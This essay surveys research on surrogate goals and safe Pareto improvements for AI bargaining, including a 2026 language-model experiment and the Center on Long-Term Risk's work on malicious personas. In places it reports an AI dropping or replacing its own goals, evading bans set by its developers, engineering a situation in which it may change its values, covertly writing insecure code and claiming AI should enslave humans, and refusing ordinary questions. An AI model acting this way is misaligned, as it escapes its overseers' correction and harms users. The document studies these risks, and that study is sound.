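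Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this mathematically. The victim can give up an amount R or refuse. If the victim refuses, the threatener can carry out the threat, causing the victim a loss of T, or do nothing. If everyone knew that the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat, the victim could safely refuse. Baumann therefore supposes that some threateners would gain, perhaps by protecting their reputation, and that the victim cannot tell which ones. The victim gives in if R is smaller than T multiplied by the probability that the threatener would carry out the threat.

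Now add a perfectly credible surrogate. Let θₒ be what the threatener gets from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θₛ what it gets from carrying out one against the surrogate. Either number can be negative, and only the threatener knows them. It threatens the surrogate if θₛ is larger, so the victim's expected benefit is

p × T × P(θₛ > θₒ),

where p is the probability that the threatener carries out the threat. But whenever θₛ is larger, the threatener is also in a stronger bargaining position. Baumann calculates the cost of this with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The victim's expected loss is

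(α/2) × E[max(θₛ − θₒ, 0)],

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is.

In Baumann's example, both payoffs follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If their averages are equal, the surrogate attracts only half the threats. Raising the surrogate's average by 2 increases this share to about 92% but more than triples the expected bargaining loss. Baumann concludes that the victim cannot make this loss arbitrarily small and still expect the surrogate to attract most threats. For some values of T, p and α, no surrogate would be worth adopting. However, a larger T increases the benefit without changing the loss, so the case for a surrogate is strongest when the threatened harm is enormous, as it would be in an s-risk.

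In *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, Baumann (2019) considers a threatener who is unsure how vulnerable each goal is. Vulnerability covers how much the victim cares about the goal, how many resources an attack would take and whether others would punish the attacker. The threatener picks the target with the higher expected utility, which may not be the one with the higher average vulnerability.

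In one of Baumann's examples, a threatener gets a utility of 1 − 1/x from attacking a goal with vulnerability x. The threatener does very badly if the victim barely cares about the goal, and gains little extra if the victim cares enormously. Suppose Bob knows that the vulnerability of Alice's life is 2, and thinks the sphere's is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The sphere's average is also 2, but threatening her life is worth 0.5 to him and threatening to make the sphere is worth only about 0.33. Even if the 3 were a million, he would still prefer to threaten her life, because threatening to make the sphere would be worth slightly less than 0.5.

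Alice therefore has to reassure Bob about the worst case, and making her possible dread of the sphere more extreme may not help. Baumann suspects that a victim can more easily raise a threatener's estimate than make it more certain. If so, the surrogate may have to be much more vulnerable than the original goal. He leaves open whether real threateners have preferences of this kind. A threatener who likes taking risks might prefer the more uncertain target.

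### A goal that never affects behaviour

The other main obstacle is that Baumann wants a surrogate goal to be credible to threateners but also to make no difference to behavior until someone makes a threat. These requirements conflict because people learn what others value largely by watching them. If Alice takes her medicine and avoids dark alleys, Bob can see that she wants to live, but if her surrogate goal is well chosen, nothing she does before a threat shows him that she minds platinum spheres.

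Alice could spend some money on preventing spheres to show that she means it, but that would waste resources on something that doesn't matter. Baumann would prefer AI systems whose goals are transparent to everyone. This would solve the problem only if the threatener can inspect the AI, which its owner may have other reasons not to allow.

The version of *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* on Baumann's own website adds two more difficulties. The first is that a surrogate goal may not be credible. In a fist fight, your opponent assumes that you would hate a punch in the face because everyone does, but nobody will believe that you would hate a light tap on the chest even more. A large part of the population might have to adopt the same surrogate goal before it became credible, and Baumann thinks this may partly explain why we rarely see surrogate goals in practice. The second difficulty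 is that carrying out the original threat may have other benefits for the person making it. A punch can knock you out and stop you from fighting back, which a tap cannot do. Similarly, someone who threatens to destroy an AI's servers may want the AI out of the way, and creating a sphere would not achieve that.

### Would Alice keep the goal?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, independently came up with a similar idea and rejected it. Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017) is about outcomes worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that has an exact model of what humans value also has a model of what they would hate most. A single error that reversed the sign of its utility function could make it pursue the outcome they would hate most, and an extortionist could threaten to cause that outcome.

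One could tell the AI that the worst possible thing is a piece of paper with a particular long number written on it. After a sign error, the AI would fill the universe with such papers, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Extortionists would also threaten to produce the papers. But Yudkowsky argues that the AI would notice that the papers are likely to appear only because its utility function singles them out, and that it would therefore leave that part out when it built a successor.

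Baumann adds that the AI might also replace its surrogate goal repeatedly. In the numerical example, if Alice dreads the sphere as much as death, her expected loss by her new values is still 28. Deleting the surrogate gains her nothing if Bob goes back to threatening her life. But replacing the sphere with a copper cube would reduce her expected loss to 8, by the same reasoning that led her to choose the sphere. She could then replace the cube too. None of these objects would hurt her by her original values, but Bob might lose track of which one she currently dreads and threaten her life instead.

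Baumann replies that Alice can commit to not changing her utility function again, for instance by valuing its preservation for its own sake. He admits that it is unclear how to implement this, since she may later discover a good reason to change some other goal. A reader commenting on *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* objected that an AI could get around this rule and Baumann's other bans. It might change how it makes decisions to resist extortion, or even end its own existence to escape the threat of spheres.

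The same reader preferred a surrogate that would sometimes occur naturally, which Yudkowsky had also suggested. If the event will happen anyway, the AI can't prevent it by ceasing to care about it. The event should take little effort to prevent. This gives up some of the non-interference that Baumann wanted, but it could help with credibility, because others would see the AI working to prevent the event. For early AIs, Yudkowsky preferred the more drastic solution of giving them limited tasks and no full description of human values, so that they never contain the information needed to work out what people would find worse than death.

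Baumann's other reply is that some agents would not need to modify themselves. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that looks best according to its prior beliefs, instead of choosing the best action at each moment (LessWrong, *Updateless Decision Theory*). If the best policy by Alice's original values is to treat the sphere as a serious threat, she will do so without coming to hate spheres, and so has no new goal to delete or replace. But she might instead conclude that the best policy is to refuse every threat, in which case she has no use for a surrogate. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), by Anthony DiGiovanni, treats the decision to follow this theory as a commitment. It also warns that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other commitments about how it will bargain.

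## What became of the proposals after 2018

After publishing two mathematical notes on surrogate goals in 2019, Baumann turned to broader work on s-risks. He co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, and in 2020 he and David Althaus published *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. According to the summary in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, the paper starts from the observation that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. Baumann's 2022 book, *Avoiding the Worst*, discusses technology as well as moral advocacy and politics, both of which he had excluded from his 2018 definition of worst-case AI safety.

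The *About us* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still gives the charity's goal as addressing "worst-case risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI", but its two current research agendas have other names, safe Pareto improvements and model personas. The first grew out of surrogate goals, partly through the 2020 agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which proposed technical and governance research on avoiding conflict between powerful AI systems. CLR says the 2020 agenda still influences its priorities, especially its work on safe Pareto improvements.

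### From surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), Caspar Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asked how people can secure such an improvement when they bargain through representatives whose behavior they can't predict.

Suppose two countries send delegates to settle who gets a piece of land. Each delegate can demand all of it or hold back. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. If both demand it, they go to war and each loses 5. Before the talks, the governments agree to leave their armies at home and tell the delegates to act as if a clash would still cost each country 5. The delegates face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both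 demand the land, the result is now a deadlock, worth 0 to each country, instead of a war.

Each country gains 1.5 on average if the chance of war was 30%, and loses nothing if it was zero. The governments don't have to know which is true or agree on how to divide the land fairly.

DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives a general definition. Let p stand for the strategies the agents would otherwise use, and uᵢ(p) for what agent i gets when they use them. A change f to those strategies is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if

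uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every agent i and every p in P,

where P is the set of strategies the agents might have started with. The words "every p" are what make the improvement safe. A peace treaty that helps both sides on average might still hurt one of them if the other was going to back down anyway, but an SPI can't.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, the governments don't know how the delegates will play any game they are given. The two researchers assume only that delegates avoid any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. The governments then replace the real game with another, as in the example, where the delegates treat a deadlock as if it were a war.

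A surrogate goal is approximately a safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni suggests biasing Alice's responses slightly so that Bob has a reason to threaten to make the platinum sphere rather than to kill her. Alice should be as likely to give in to a threat against the surrogate as to an equally credible threat against her life that would cost Bob α times as much to carry out. If α is 1.2, threatening to make a sphere that costs 5 gives Bob the same chance of payment as threatening a murder that costs 6, so he would prefer the first threat. A larger α also compensates for a threatener's doubt that the sphere will work, which was one of Baumann's main worries.

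On this account, Alice doesn't have to dislike spheres, as long as she responds to threats in the right way. But she would then need some other way to commit herself to those responses, because by her own values it is never worth giving anything up to prevent a sphere.

Oesterheld himself has pointed out a limit to this guarantee. An SPI does at least as well as letting the delegates play the original game, but it is not guaranteed to do better than every other instruction the governments could have given. One government might prefer to tell its delegate to demand the land whatever happens, and hope that the other side backs down.

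Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé tried to deal with this by looking for ways to improve on any starting strategy. They studied agents that bargain through computer programs able to read each other's code. A renegotiation program makes its usual demand, but if bargaining fails and the other program also renegotiates, it proposes a less destructive outcome. For example, suppose one AI demands half the control over a successor, while another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If both renegotiate, they still make the same demands and fail to agree, but then fight for control without the device.

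The three researchers proved that, under certain assumptions about what the agents believe, each agent prefers to use renegotiation. Each is also guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no agent can do better without another doing worse. In the example of the two countries, that payoff is 0, which is much better than −5 but no more than a country gets if it simply lets the other have the land. They also proved that renegotiation can't guarantee more.

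### Would agents bargain harder?

The definition takes the agents' original strategies as given. Vojta Kovarik, another researcher, objected that this is unrealistic because agents choose their strategies, and may choose more aggressive ones if they expect an SPI to protect them. People with insurance sometimes take more risks for the same reason.

With the same numbers as before, Bob expects to gain 7 if Alice gives in to 80% of his threats. Suppose Alice knows that she will soon have a surrogate goal. Since the worst that can then happen is that someone makes a platinum sphere, she trains her AI to give in only half the time. Bob's expected gain falls to 2.5. If he expects this, he has no reason to accept the sphere as a target and may keep threatening her life.

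Oesterheld accepts that this would be a problem. If someone plans to hand their resources to an AI in 20 years, knowing that it will have a surrogate goal should not change the decisions they make until then, including how to train the AI.

DiGiovanni proposes two ways to make this condition precise. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had refused to take part in the SPI, so the other side loses nothing by taking part. Under foreknowledge independence, the agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse.

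The difference matters when an agent sets its demands early. Suppose an AI demands 60% of some resource whether or not its rival takes part, which satisfies participation independence. But if it would have demanded only 50% had it known the rival would refuse, it has raised its demand because it expected protection. If the rival refuses, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. Some SPI researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, though DiGiovanni finds the case for requiring it less clear than the case for participation independence.

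DiGiovanni writes that Baumann's threatener-neutrality, which concerns how attractive threats are to Bob, helped inspire foreknowledge independence. The newer condition applies to Alice's demands instead, and covers decisions she makes long before Bob appears. If this condition is necessary, the case for adopting surrogate goals before any other bargaining commitments is stronger, because an AI has something to lose when it decides how tough to be only if it already wants to prevent the sphere.

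Bob would find it hard to check any of this, because he would need to know what Alice would have done if she had expected him to refuse, and she may not know that herself. The existing proofs assume that agents can verify exactly how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether a surrogate goal could make such verification unnecessary. If Alice gave her AI the goal and left all the bargaining to it, Bob might only have to verify the goal. This looks promising, but few companies or governments would hand over all their bargaining before making any important decisions about it.

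Two other obstacles could keep agents from using SPIs. They might insist on different SPIs, which would replace the old bargaining problem with a new one. Renegotiation partly solves this, because an agent can offer a set of fallback outcomes, none of them better for the other side than complete surrender would be. An agent might also fear that rivals who refuse SPIs will bargain harder against anyone who uses them. DiGiovanni replies that an agent can withhold the fallback from such rivals, removing their reason to bargain harder. But a rival may know only that its opponent uses SPIs, and treat that alone as a reason to demand more.

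### Surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published the results of trying to give surrogate goals to language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In the ordinary version of one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys an expensive listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its money instead. A model with the surrogate goal should be as likely to give in to the second threat as it originally was to the first.

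The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. They also fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained it further on examples. In the simplest version of fine-tuning, each example paired a threat to burn money with the model's earlier answer to the corresponding ordinary threat.

A third method split the task into three steps:

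1. Detect: the model decides whether the situation contains a surrogate threat.
2. Translate: if it does, the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat that someone would otherwise have made.
3. Respond: the model answers the rewritten threat, or the original text if it found no surrogate threat.

Each step takes place in a separate conversation. In the last one, the prompt contains only a threat to spread rumours and doesn't mention that the real threat was to burn money. This matters because the model may be less likely to give in if the prompt reveals that the threat is harmless. If detection and translation work perfectly, the response must match the model's usual behaviour. The fourth method is the same, except that it uses a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

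They put each scenario to a model 20 times to estimate how often it gave in. If p is the original probability of giving in to the ordinary threat, and q is the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat after the change, the error is the average of

(q − p)²

over all the scenarios. Fine-tuning had the smallest error, with the three-step method close behind. The simple prompt did much worse. The order was the same for every language model on which the researchers compared the methods. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt did not.

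Fine-tuning a model on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from the more powerful GPT-4. This makes sense because the aim was to preserve how the model already responded to threats, whether well or badly.

The researchers then tested whether the methods also changed how the models responded to burning money when nobody was making a threat, using 1,216 situations such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. Baumann had hoped for a goal that would have no effect in such cases. The three-step method changed the models' probability of acting to save the money by roughly 1–5%, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5% if the model could reason before answering, and by more than 10% if it could not. Fine-tuning best copied the response to threats, but it changed the probability by about 9%, more than the three-step method did.

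The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4's scores did not fall, but the prompt made it far more likely to refuse when the researchers asked whether it agreed with various statements. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on the ability tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall, and the evidence supports them except in the case of GPT-3.5, which refused to translate threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

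These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the fine-tuning took place in April 2024. A current model might follow the simple prompt much better, so the ranking of methods may already be out of date. The models' original behaviour was also partly artificial, because the researchers rewrote the prompts until the models gave more varied answers and stopped giving in to pointless threats. Before that, some models tended never to give in to threats, which makes a surrogate goal trivial to implement because the model refuses both kinds of threat. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to real ones. The experiment therefore shows that a model can transfer a pattern of responses from one kind of threat to another, but not that the pattern is sensible.

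The scenarios were also simple, because each ordinary threat had an obvious surrogate and the model could only give in or refuse. A real business might respond to a smear campaign with its own advertisements, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A real threat might also affect a third party whom the surrogate would not.

The experiment's largest gap is that no threatener chose between the two targets, so it tested only the victim's side of the problem. The main difficulties Baumann identified, credibility and private information, both concern that choice. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. To cover the threatener's side, someone would need to do this with threateners who can choose their target.

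### CLR's current research

CLR's SPI agenda, also published in April 2026, aims to stop people or early AIs from accidentally making it impossible for future AIs to implement SPIs. It doesn't propose putting surrogate goals into today's AI systems. In *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, DiGiovanni (2026) expects future AIs will most likely be better placed than people to implement SPIs, for instance because they can make more credible commitments.

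A sensible safety rule could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then wipes out humanity. Nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal, so the AI can't adopt one. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. But this would allow the AI to change its own goals in that situation, and a misaligned AI might try to bring the situation about. DiGiovanni considers the added risk minimal.

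The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda has three parts: testing whether models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, working out when agents would agree to SPIs and explaining the findings to AI companies, and preparing for AI systems to do some of the research. DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given plenty of background. In a comment on the agenda, a reader asked for a list of example scenarios in which SPIs should help. A respondent agreed that concrete scenarios are important. The request is fair because the theory is now much more developed than any account of who would use SPIs, and against whom.

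Progress on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) is slow because few people work on them. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) describes its capacity for SPI work as very limited. Of its eight summer fellows, one worked on SPIs and six on model personas. CLR also planned a four-week online course for August to find more SPI researchers, and intended to hire some.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies how training produces malicious model personas (personas are the characters that language models take on). This work followed a change of direction in CLR's *2025 Plans*, which called for most of its research to go into language-model experiments that outsiders could easily assess, partly to build a reputation among AI companies and safety researchers.

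The best-known result came from a team that included CLR researchers. They trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. Some of the leading models gave misaligned answers up to half the time. The team called this emergent misalignment.

CLR researchers later helped develop a countermeasure called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model to show the unwanted trait during training, then leave out the instruction when people use the model. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included a statement that the model always speaks Spanish, it learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English. The instruction already makes Spanish answers likely, so training does less to change the model's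 general habits. Later work at CLR found that prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring the trait out.

In mid-2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) decided to narrow this agenda to malevolent personas. That focus recalls the dictators in Althaus and Baumann's paper, but CLR does not cite the paper as the reason. The work also resembles the fail-safe measures of 2016 and 2018. In 2023 Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton asked in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* which kinds of misalignment would be especially bad and whether anyone could prevent them even if alignment failed. Gloor had asked much the same question in 2016. CLR does credit Baumann by name on its pages for surrogate goals and threatener-neutrality.

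The rest of Baumann's list has no obvious successor in CLR's update, which doesn't mention backup utility functions, tripwires baited with s-risks, or machines that detect suffering. His wish that an AI should not make threats of its own comes closest to having one, since a malevolent persona is presumably more likely to make threats.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) depends on individual donors and foundations, which is consistent with Baumann's forecast of who would pay for such work. CLR set out to raise $400,000 for 2026. In its appeal, it proposed to hire one to three researchers for model personas and one to study whether attempts to reduce s-risks might make them worse (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). It listed no new post for safe Pareto improvements.
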